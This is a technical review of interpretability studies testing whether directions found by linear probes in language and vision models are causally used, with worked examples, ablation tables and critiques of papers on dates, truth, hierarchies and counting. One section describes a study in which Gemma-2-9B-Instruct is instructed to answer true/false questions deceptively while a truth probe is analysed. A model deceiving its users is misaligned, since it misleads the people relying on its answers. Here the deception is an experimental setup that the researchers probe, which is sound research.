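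A swap along $(1,-1)$ fails in the same way, because it subtracts from the second component whatever it adds to the first. The intervention that works reads $z$ with the probe and writes the change along the class-mean difference. Moving from $z$ to $z'$ this way gives $(z'+n,\; n)$ and an output of $z'+2n$, as if only the concept had changed. Grant and colleagues' general formula for interchange interventions allows this because its invertible matrix can use different directions for reading and writing, while a swap along a single direction must use the same one for both.

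The probe's direction also depends on how the researcher trained it. Many probes include a penalty on large weights. With a penalty $\lambda$, the probe in the example points along $(\sigma^2+\lambda,\; -\sigma^2)$, so a heavier penalty turns it from $(1,-1)$ towards $(1,0)$. With $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$ it points along $(2,-1)$. Ablating that direction leaves an output of $0.6z + 1.8n$, so the concept now seems to be partly used, even though the concept and the network are the same as before.

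### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists knew about this problem before most language-model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from many sensors, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. An electrode that records only noise can get a large weight in the filter, because subtracting its recording removes noise from the others. A map of the filter would then mark a brain region unrelated to the signal.

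Haufe and colleagues also give a conversion. For one concept, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h)}$$

For a least-squares probe, $\Sigma w = c$, so the pattern points along $c$. If the concept has two equally common values, coded as $\pm 1$, then $c$ is half the difference between the class means. So the difference of means, which researchers often use for steering, gives the pattern, while an ordinary probe gives the filter.

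The pattern has a clear advantage for ablation because removing the difference between two class means makes the means equal, so $c$ is zero and a least-squares probe finds nothing. But the pattern also contains everything else that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be shorter, the difference of means will include information about length, and ablating it could change the output by removing that information.

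Marks and Tegmark (2024) compared the direction a probe finds with the direction the model reads in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They noticed that if truth and an unrelated feature lie along directions that are not at right angles, a logistic probe tilts away from the truth direction to avoid the unrelated feature. They therefore also tried the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. To test whether the models used these directions, they asked Llama 2 models to label statements as true or false, then added each direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. In most comparisons, the difference of means shifted the labels more than the logistic direction did, although both classified new statements about equally well.

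### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Earlier critics of probing mostly had other concerns, such as whether a probe was just memorising words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

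On ELMo, a language model from 2018, the popular probes with hidden layers were not selective. Measuring selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers, because part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but much more selective on the second. Selectivity is a property of the probe and the activations, so it cannot show whether the model uses what the probe finds. The probe in the worked example has two weights and could memorise almost nothing, yet ablating its direction does not change the output.

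Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could recover properties that were of no use to the task. They traced much of this information to their models' pretrained word vectors. In synthetic tasks, probes scored well above chance even for properties that the researchers had distributed randomly in the data. A model can therefore retain information about a property simply because it was in the input.

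Amnesic probing, an erasure experiment by Elazar and colleagues, came closest to testing whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, removed the direction it found, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no such classifier could detect the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Because amnesic probing repeats the removal, it is less exposed to the filter problem than a single ablation. In the worked example, the first round removes $(1,-1)$ and changes nothing, but a second probe would then find $(1,1)$, and removing that as well reduces the output to zero. However, the second round also deletes all the noise, which the model may use for something else. The removal can also be incomplete, as Canby and colleagues found with BERT.

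### Calendar dates in Gemma

Fadnavis and colleagues recently reported a stark mismatch between the direction a probe finds and the direction the model uses. They asked language models how many days lie between two dates, such as March 5 and June 10. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. They trained a probe to read the date, using 3,650 other prompts, ten for each day of the year. The probe predicted the sine and cosine of the day's angle on a yearly circle, because December 31 is next to January 1.

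At layer 1, where all the main ablations took place, the probe explained 98.1% of the variance on prompts it had not seen ($R^2 = 0.981$). The paper also reports an $R^2$ of 0.996, at layer 20. Removing the probe's directions at layer 1 lowered accuracy on the duration questions from 39.5% to 38.9%. In a separate run, removing a four-dimensional subspace found by training lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

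A date probe at layer 21 of Pythia 1.4B reached an $R^2$ of 0.956 even before training, when the model's weights were random. By the end of training, the best layer was layer 4, at 0.998. Random layers transform the tokens of a date but preserve information about them, so a probe can still recover the date. Most of the probe's success therefore cannot be evidence of anything the network learned.

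Removing a trained subspace caused the same collapse in three more models. Performance fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B (layer 0), from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B (layer 8), and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B (layer 3). On two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B, single-digit addition and moving along a number line, probes were perfectly accurate, but removing the directions they found did no harm. Removing trained subspaces lowered performance by 68 points on addition and 20 on the number line. These tests were small, with 25 addition prompts and 60 number-line prompts.

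#### What an angle of 88° means

The "readout-mediator angle" in the paper's title is the angle between the probe's subspace and the trained one. To compute it, one finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to those, and so on, and averages the angles within the pairs. With four trained dimensions, Fadnavis and colleagues measured an average angle of 87.9°.

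This sounds dramatic but is what chance would produce. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, which puts them within about 1.2° of a right angle. For two random four-dimensional subspaces the corresponding figure is

$$\arccos\sqrt{4/2304} = \arccos(1/24) \approx 87.6^\circ$$

and random subspaces that the researchers generated averaged 88.0°. Fadnavis and colleagues give this baseline themselves and say that the probe is no closer to the trained subspace than a random one would be. That is correct, but near-orthogonality is the default for any two directions without a particular reason to align. Probes for the month, the season and the day of the week landed near the same value. So did non-linear probes, which makes the finding look robust but adds little, because unrelated directions would all do this.

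Nor does the angle predict how much an ablation will hurt. These are results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 1:

| What the ablation removed | Accuracy lost, in points | Angle to the trained subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
| Repeatedly trained probes (INLP) | 0.0 | 88.1° |
| LEACE | −1.0 | 86.8° |
| Main directions of the output gradient | 5 to 6 | 85.3° |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 18.5 | 86.7° |
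| Trained subspace | 42.0 | 0° |

LEACE erases a concept's linear traces with as small a change as possible. The LEACE and PCA subspaces were equally far from the trained subspace, yet ablating the LEACE subspace was harmless, while ablating the PCA subspace lowered performance by 18.5 points. The first-order formula explains how this can happen. An ablation's effect is a product, and one of its factors is $u^\top h$, the amount of activation along the direction, which the angle doesn't measure. PCA selects directions where that amount is large. The date probe's four-dimensional version removed only 3.1% of the activation's length, less than the 4.1% that a random subspace removed, as one might expect from a formula that favours low-variance directions.

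The paper also lists mean projection, which removes differences between class means, on the same line as PCA, with a loss of 18.5 points. If that figure holds for mean projection separately, it fits the worked example well, since removing the pattern there does harm while removing the filter does not. The LEACE result fits less well, because completely erasing the date should also hurt a model that uses the date at that point.

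#### Whether the damaging subspace carries the date

The paper describes the four-dimensional subspace as the result of DAS. DAS trains on swaps, but Fadnavis and colleagues trained the subspace so that removing it would make the right answer as unlikely as possible. Such training will find whatever information the model most needs to answer. That could be the date, but the model also needs to represent that it is answering a question and that the answer should be a number.

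There is some evidence that the subspace is related to dates. The vocabulary items closest to its directions are the names of the first months. Removing the subspace left accuracy at 100% on addition and counting prompts, though accuracy on a set of subtraction questions fell by 10 points. Five training runs from different starting points also found overlapping subspaces, 12° to 34° apart, so the result is not specific to one run. However, the directions whose removal does the most damage could be just as stable across runs if they carried something other than the date.

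Other results in the same paper suggest that losing the date does not explain the ablation's effect. After the ablation, no answer began with a number, but a model that had lost only the dates should still guess a number of days. The loss on the right answer rose by 68.8 nats (natural-log units), whereas guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of only about 12.5 nats. The ablated model therefore did far worse than uniform guessing, giving the right answer a probability below one in $10^{29}$. Removing any one of the four directions raised the loss by at most 0.51 nats. Fadnavis and colleagues take this as a sign that the four directions work together. It could equally mean that removing all four produces activations that never occur in the unmodified network.

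Removing the damaging subspace also removed 19.4% of the activation's length, nearly five times as much as removing the random subspaces, so the random control was not matched for the amount removed. Within a prompt, the subspace's share of the activation was about 5% at the names of months but 13% at the space after the first month and 11% at the final "is". The sparse features most aligned with the subspace respond to "is" and other forms of "to be". The amount of the activation that lay in the subspace gave no detectable information about the day of the year, although this measure would miss a date encoded by position within the subspace.

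The location of the ablation may explain part of this. According to the implementation notes, it was applied at "the pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer. After so few layers, little information about the two dates may have reached that token. Removing a date direction there would then not hurt performance, even if the model relies heavily on the dates at other positions.

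Swapping the subspace's contents between runs could settle whether it carries the date. If it does, replacing its contents in a run about March with those from a run about May should change the model's answer by about two months. Fadnavis and colleagues don't score any such swap within one model. In their closest experiment, they moved activations within the subspace towards those for dates half a year away and reported a shift of 71 days, while the probe's error was only 5.7 days. But they measured the shift by finding the nearest date in the same subspace, not from the model's answers.

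*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) illustrates the missing test with month arithmetic in a Llama model. Inserting "January" from one prompt into a run on "one month after July" should change the answer to February. If the inserted part carries the number of months instead, the answer should change in a different but equally predictable way. The researchers used low-dimensional subspaces to change the month and the number of months separately just before the feed-forward block in layer 18. They could swap the answer itself immediately after that block.

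*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied several controls that the calendar study lacks. It found a one-dimensional subspace where swapping values between prompts changes a verb's tense. Random subspaces did not control tense systematically, and the researchers also repeated the search on an untrained model. When they swapped in values from prompts about unrelated topics that were neither years nor numbers, the model produced the predicted tense 0% of the time in most layers, but up to 46% of the time in some.

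Probes on cyclic concepts can also succeed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used a similar circular probe for days and months, and swapping one point on the circle for another changed the model's answers. This counts against the suggestion in *When and How Long?* that its mismatch is a general failure of probing. Unlike *When and How Long?*, the 2024 paper reduced the activations to their main directions of variation before training the probe. This may matter because it excludes the low-variance directions that an unrestricted least-squares probe tends to favour.

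*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also started from class means, using the average activation for each number of characters so far in a line of text. Removing the main directions of those averages greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Altering the count within a six-dimensional subspace then changed where the model broke the line. The ablation's effect was specific and the alteration's was predicted, so these results are much better evidence that a subspace carries a quantity than a fall to 0% accuracy is.

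The calendar study therefore shows less than its headline contrast between 0.6 and 42 points implies. Removing the direction found by a highly accurate date probe can be harmless at one layer, and the probe can achieve most of its accuracy on an untrained network. It remains unclear whether the model computes durations from the trained subspace or merely needs that subspace to produce any answer.

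### A truth probe split into features

While the calendar study compares whole subspaces, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single probe. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. The probe used the layer 20 activation at the last token of the prompt to separate true from false statements. It scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

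They split the activation into features with a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by $|w^\top d_i|$, their alignment with the probe, and again by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each one. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. Chance would give 0.6, so the features most aligned with the probe do overlap with those the model's preference is most sensitive to, but only slightly.

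Next they ablated three equal-sized sets of features. The shared set contained features near the top of both rankings, the probe-only set contained features that aligned strongly with the probe but were not near the top of the model's ranking, and the third set was random. With 16 features in each set, removing the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. The probe's reading changed more after the probe-only ablation (24%) than after the shared one (5%). When they chose features on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap in flipped answers narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

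The title suggests a harsher verdict on probes than these results support. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction as a whole affects the model's answers. The fitting method may help explain this. It is a published method that predicts activations from the labels "true" and "false" and from whether a statement is negated, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the label from the activation. The resulting direction is therefore closer to a pattern than to a filter, and the worked example gives some reason to expect ablating it to have an effect.

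They had also considered a logistic probe but rejected it because its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting, but its top 30 features did not stay the same. Their overlap with the unpenalised probe's top 30, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list, fell from 0.62 at a light penalty to 0.07 at the heaviest.

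A last comparison shows where the alignment ranking goes wrong. It uses $w^\top d_i$ and ignores $f_i$, so a feature can rank highly even if it is hardly ever active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a selection that also took activation into account, still without using the model's output:

| What they ablated at layer 20 | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
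| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top 16 by alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top 16 by gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing 16 features selected for their actual contribution to the probe had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction. Only three of them were among the 16 features most aligned with the direction. Removing those 16 most aligned features had a weak effect, even though it took away 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the shared set, so size alone does not explain the weak effect. The random set is a weak control because most features in such a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and removing them changes almost nothing.

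It is less clear that the effective features represent whether a statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of directional control. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so far more answers could flip in that direction. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that favour the word "True" regardless of the statement could produce the same result. Swapping the features between a true and a false statement would distinguish the two explanations.

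### Accuracy and causality for hierarchical concepts

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran something closer to that test on a larger scale. They studied which parent category a thing belongs to, such as France for Paris or soccer players for Lionel Messi, across places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They scored every direction on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often the direction identifies the right parent from the activation. Causality is how often subtracting the original parent's direction and adding another parent's makes the model rate the new parent as more likely.

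They compared three ways to find directions. One used the mean activation of each parent's members, and another trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The third, linear hierarchical encoding (LHE), measures how small changes to the activation for "Tokyo" affect the later activation for "Japan", averages these effects over many examples, and inverts the resulting map to get a direction for each parent. Unlike $\Sigma^{-1}c$, this direction depends on the layers that process the concept.

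On Llama 3.1 8B, LHE scored 0.75 for accuracy and 0.56 for causality. The support vector machine scored 0.55 and 0.35, and the class means scored 0.40 and 0.16. Random directions of the same size had a causality of 0.0014. The poor result for class means is a reason not to treat Marks and Tegmark's finding as a general rule, especially since the support vector machine also beat them at steering. However, the support vector machine had an advantage because its training data included some of the test examples.

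Even with LHE, the two scores could come far apart:

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: causality | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, LHE was slightly more accurate on Qwen3 14B than on Llama but steered it much less often. Sakata and colleagues describe this as the familiar gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. But they kept only examples for which the model had picked the right parent in a multiple-choice test, so the model must have used information about the parent in some form. Qwen3 14B's causality of 0.12 therefore more likely means that LHE found the wrong direction, or that the intervention was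 too weak or crude, than that the model ignores what kind of organism something is. The intervention added the same direction at every layer, which may suit some models better than others.

Reading and steering differed more clearly when Sakata and colleagues learned the map in one domain and applied it in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked. A single map for all domains and levels of the hierarchy still reached an accuracy of 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B, with a causality of 0.36. Some signs of a category seem to be common to many domains, and a readout can rely on them, while the directions that change the model's answers are more specific to each domain.

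In their most demanding test, Sakata and colleagues edited only a place's immediate parent and then asked about the levels above it. If Tokyo's parent changes from Japan to China, the model should still put Tokyo in Eastern Asia. If the parent changes to France, the region should become Western Europe and the continent Europe. With LHE on Llama 3.1 8B, the levels that should have stayed the same did so in 85% of cases. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in only 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. One edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Damage to the activation would be very unlikely to produce that combination of answers.

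## Layers and moments where a concept is readable but has no effect

A probe can mislead researchers about which layer uses a concept, as well as which direction. Since Alain and Bengio, researchers have often trained a separate probe at every layer and plotted accuracy against depth. The highest point of the curve is often a poor guide to where the network works with the concept, because many curves have no clear peak. Accuracy rises through the early and middle layers and then stays high. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), for example, probes predicted how many more tokens the language model Qwen3-4B would write. Their error fell mostly in the middle third of the network and then levelled off.

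### Why accuracy stays high in late layers

The main reason is that layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ reads a concept at layer $\ell$. At a later layer $L$, the same probe reads

$$w^\top h_L = w^\top h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w^\top (a_k + m_k)$$

If later updates add nothing along $w$, the reading stays the same whether or not any later block uses it. If they do add something, a newly trained probe can often find another direction with less interference.

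*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream's dimensions to memory, where information stays until a layer deletes it. The paper also reports hints that some attention heads and neurons delete information by reading a value and writing its negative. Such deletion would make sense because a large transformer has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions to carry their outputs.

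In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer transformers that sort numbers. They let the first feed-forward block read the first attention block's output, then subtracted that output from the residual stream. In the 17 models that needed both attention blocks, an average of 99.9% of predictions stayed the same. The attention output normally remains in the stream to the end, although almost nothing after that feed-forward block needs it. Removing the first feed-forward block's own output just before the unembedding made little difference in 12 models, but in the other five at most 47% of predictions stayed the same.

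A value can also be readable at a token position where it can no longer affect the answer. In a language model, the activation at an earlier position can affect the answer only if attention carries information from it to a later position. This is impossible after the last attention block, even if a probe can still read the value there.

In practice, most transfer of information between positions seems to end much earlier. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions in maths problems and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. They also replaced one token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average on an arithmetic prompt. This had an effect up to about the middle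 of the network and hardly any after that. The late layers still contribute, but mostly to the prediction at their own position.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for intervening

Probe accuracy that is the same at every layer does not show where a concept has its effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the single direction used for the intervention was a better guide because its accuracy fell in the second half of the network. But it was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so it did not single out layer 5 either.

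Even a probe accuracy curve with a peak can be misleading. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained probes to identify who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John leaves, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary does. They then copied activations from one sentence into another and looked for the layer where this best corrected the model's answers on "promised" sentences.

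| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later, but the evidence is thin. The benchmark has only 48 sentences, and they tried swaps only from the probe's best layer onwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak. In the smaller models, the probes also failed on "promised"-type sentences with unfamiliar verbs, so they may have learned which verbs go with which answer. The 14B model's probe passed that check, but its swaps worked about equally well from layer 22 to layer 27.

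### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that some information in one network could be decoded but had no causal effect, and that some had a causal effect but could not be decoded. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token called CLS gathers information from the patches, and a classifier uses CLS after the last layer to produce the answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer version to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, until it made no mistakes on test images.

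The researchers then ran the model on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy with B removed. They copied a token's activation from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's answer switched between 1 and 2. Separately, they trained probes to read the total count from a single token.

| Layers | Swapping an object's token | Reading the count from an object's token | Swapping CLS | Reading the count from CLS |
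|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Adds or removes that object | Poor | No effect | Poor |
| Middle | Can import the other image's count | Weak but improving | No effect | Above 90% |
| Final | No effect | Above 90% | Imports the other image's count | High |

In the final layers, the object tokens hold a readable count that doesn't affect the answer. This has to be true of the last layer's output, because the classifier uses only the CLS token, but the effect disappeared earlier than that. In one example, Huang and Chang took the rectangle's token from an image with four objects and inserted it into a run on the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) but stayed at 1 from layer 9 onwards, while attention could still have carried the count to CLS.

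The CLS token in the middle layers is a weaker example of an unused count. After a swap there, later layers keep adding information from the image's own objects to CLS and may override the imported count. Huang and Chang suggest this explanation but call it preliminary. The network could therefore be using the earlier count in its final answer even though swapping CLS alone has no effect.

In the middle layers, the object tokens affect the answer even though the probes could barely read the count from them. Object A is present in both images, yet exchanging only its token can change the answer from 1 to 2 or back, so the token must carry information about the rest of the image. The probes may have done poorly because this information is incomplete. When the source image had three objects, the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

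Another possible reason is that the probes had too little training data. The dataset has 100 images per count, and holding out a quarter for testing leaves 750 training examples for activations of 768 numbers. A linear probe trained on so few examples can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new images, so more data might have shown that the count was readable. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy curve would have dismissed the layers where these tokens matter.

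### Readability and causal effect during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared readability with causal effect over the course of training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The lag in the title is between checkpoints, not layers. The tasks were simple choices between answers, some with distracting cues or a habitual answer that the model had to resist. Xun measured three things:

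- Internal readability is how well a probe at one chosen layer separates the labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Behavioural readability is how well the model's own answer score separates them. This score, $s$, is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit.
- Causal effect is the average change in $s$ when Xun adds the probe's direction to the activation, scaled to length 1. The result is a $z$-score, which compares this change with the effects of random directions of the same length.

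For Pythia-12B, the results were as follows:

| Training step | Internal readability | Behavioural readability | Causal effect ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 8,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 64,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

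The probes were nearly perfect in every model from the first checkpoint, while the 12B model's own answers passed 0.9 only at the last one, a gap of up to 142,000 steps. The lag before the causal effect can't be measured, because no lasting effect ever appeared. Of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, 43 had a $z$-score between −2 and 2, and about two would fall outside that range by chance. Of the five that did, four were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive, for the 12B model at step 8,000. The largest effect was 0.016 logits. Calling the effect "lagged" therefore overstates the data, because it implies that the effect eventually arrives.

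Training may also explain little of the early readability. The study did not test untrained networks for comparison, and Fadnavis and colleagues found that a date probe worked well on an untrained Pythia model.

#### Is adding a probe direction a fair test?

Xun defends the intervention as the simplest and most direct one, and says it works the same way for every model and checkpoint. If a direction that is good for reading a concept were also good for writing it, adding that direction should have an effect. The experiment is a fair test of that assumption, which clearly fails here.

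Adding a probe's direction does not fairly test whether the models use the concept. In the worked example of the filter problem, the network uses $z$, but adding any multiple of the perfect probe's direction leaves the output unchanged. Xun found no response at any strength tested, and an accurate probe can produce that result even in a network that uses the concept. The trained models must also use something related to the label, because by the last checkpoint the 2.8B model's answer score separated the labels at 0.968.

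Xun also argues that the models use the direction less and less as training goes on. The evidence is the ratio of the causal effect to the typical size of the activation's component along the direction. This ratio never exceeded 0.11% in the three largest models at the final checkpoint. But the effect is measured in logits and the component in units of activation, so the ratio is not a true percentage. In the 12B model, the component grew 57-fold while the added vector kept the same length, so the ratio would have fallen even if the model's sensitivity to the direction had not changed.

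Testing an intervention known to work would have helped to interpret the null result. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes such a test in a study of reasoning models whose final answers are decodable early. Steering along the probe's gradient at the point where the model gives its answer changed none of 400 answers, and the researchers declared the steering experiment uninterpretable. Replacing the whole activation at the same layer had an effect, but an equally large arbitrary change did not.

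Lu and colleagues also found that adding a probe direction flipped no answers at any strength. Adding the difference of class means flipped none either, but swapping whole activations did. The mismatch between filter and pattern therefore can't be the only reason steering fails. The concept may need several directions, or the steered activation may be too unlike natural ones. Steering can succeed, as it did with Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, and a success that beats random directions is informative, but a failure is only weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

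### Matching brackets

A task with a known algorithm makes it easier to tell what a network ought to compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on balanced strings such as "([{}])". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. The top of the stack is the last bracket opened and not yet closed, and it determines which closing bracket can come next. The distance between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree that the nesting forms.

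All three were decodable from the last layer to some extent. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, and the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions were worse than always guessing the average ($R^2 = -0.17$).

Sharma and colleagues then intervened and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The distance results and their random control come from the basic model, and the other results come from versions with more bracket types or deeper nesting.

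| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ablating the depth directions | 0 |
| Ablating eight distance directions | −0.015 |
| Ablating eight random directions | −0.485 |
| Blocking attention to the top of the stack | −0.967 |
| Blocking attention to a random position | −0.014 |

This evidence suggests that the network finds the matching bracket through attention and doesn't use depth or distance. But the probes took their activations from the end of the last layer, where only the unembedding can still use them. Ablating the probes' directions there can't show whether an earlier step used them. Sharma and colleagues therefore also removed the directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where an attention head attends. Removing eight dimensions reduced the share of attention on the top of the stack by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89.

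It seems that the second layer's attention uses these directions and that they then remain in the residual stream with no further effect. A control with random directions would have made this more convincing, given how much damage random ablations did there.

The accuracy measure also favours the top of the stack, which alone determines the type of the closing bracket. A network could use depth to predict whether the next bracket closes, since it must at the maximum depth and cannot at depth zero. A score based on bracket type would barely reflect this use of depth.

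Ablating the direction that a probe found for the top of the stack did far less harm than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues infer that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. This explanation can't be complete, because whatever attention retrieves must pass through the residual stream to reach the unembedding. More likely, the unembedding reads the bracket's type along a direction other than the probe's.

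The layer that performs the lookup can also vary between networks trained on the same task. One network with a different random initialization reached similar accuracy but did the lookup in its first attention layer instead of its second.

### Extracting digits

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide the cleanest example of a readable value with no effect. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. If $D$ is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

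$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. One could follow the formula directly by computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing by $B$. Three networks with different initializations averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ absent from training.

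Probes seemed to find the steps of this algorithm in a sensible order. At the token that gives $D$, they recovered $B^D$ at layer 0 with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ at layer 2 with an $R^2$ of 0.96. At the output, they recovered the answer at layer 9 with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.50 for the quotient. However, probes could also recover much of this from untrained networks.

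The prompt gives $N$, then $B$, then $D$, so only the output positions come after the $D$ token. Information at the $D$ token can therefore affect the answer only if the output positions attend to it. Darade and Thorat blocked this attention at different depths. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. This shows that the outputs depend on information they get from the $D$ token before layer 4.

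Next they tested what information the output positions take from the $D$ token. At every layer, they replaced the vectors that the output positions receive from $D$ with the corresponding vectors from a run on another prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one value and had a different correct answer.

| What differed in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
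|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Swapping in the $D$ token from a donor with a different $N$ changed no answers, though it should have changed some if the outputs used the quotient stored there. The outputs take only the value of $D$ from this token and do not use the $B^D$ and $N/B^D$ that are also readable there. The result is hard to attribute to damage from the swap, since swapping in a different $D$ produced the predicted answer almost every time.

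The network may still follow the formula. A search for the attention routes it needs showed that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions mostly separately. The network may compute a quotient there, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how the outputs combine the three values.

Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every token position, which may explain why the network computes a quotient it never uses. Processing that is useful at the output positions may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product. This could also explain why the count becomes readable from object tokens in the last layers of the vision transformer.

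### What an accuracy curve can show

A layer-by-layer curve of probe accuracy shows where a concept becomes linearly readable at a given token position. If accuracy rises, either attention has brought in information from another position or the layers have put existing information into a simpler form. If accuracy falls, the network may have deleted the information or changed it into a form the probe can't read.

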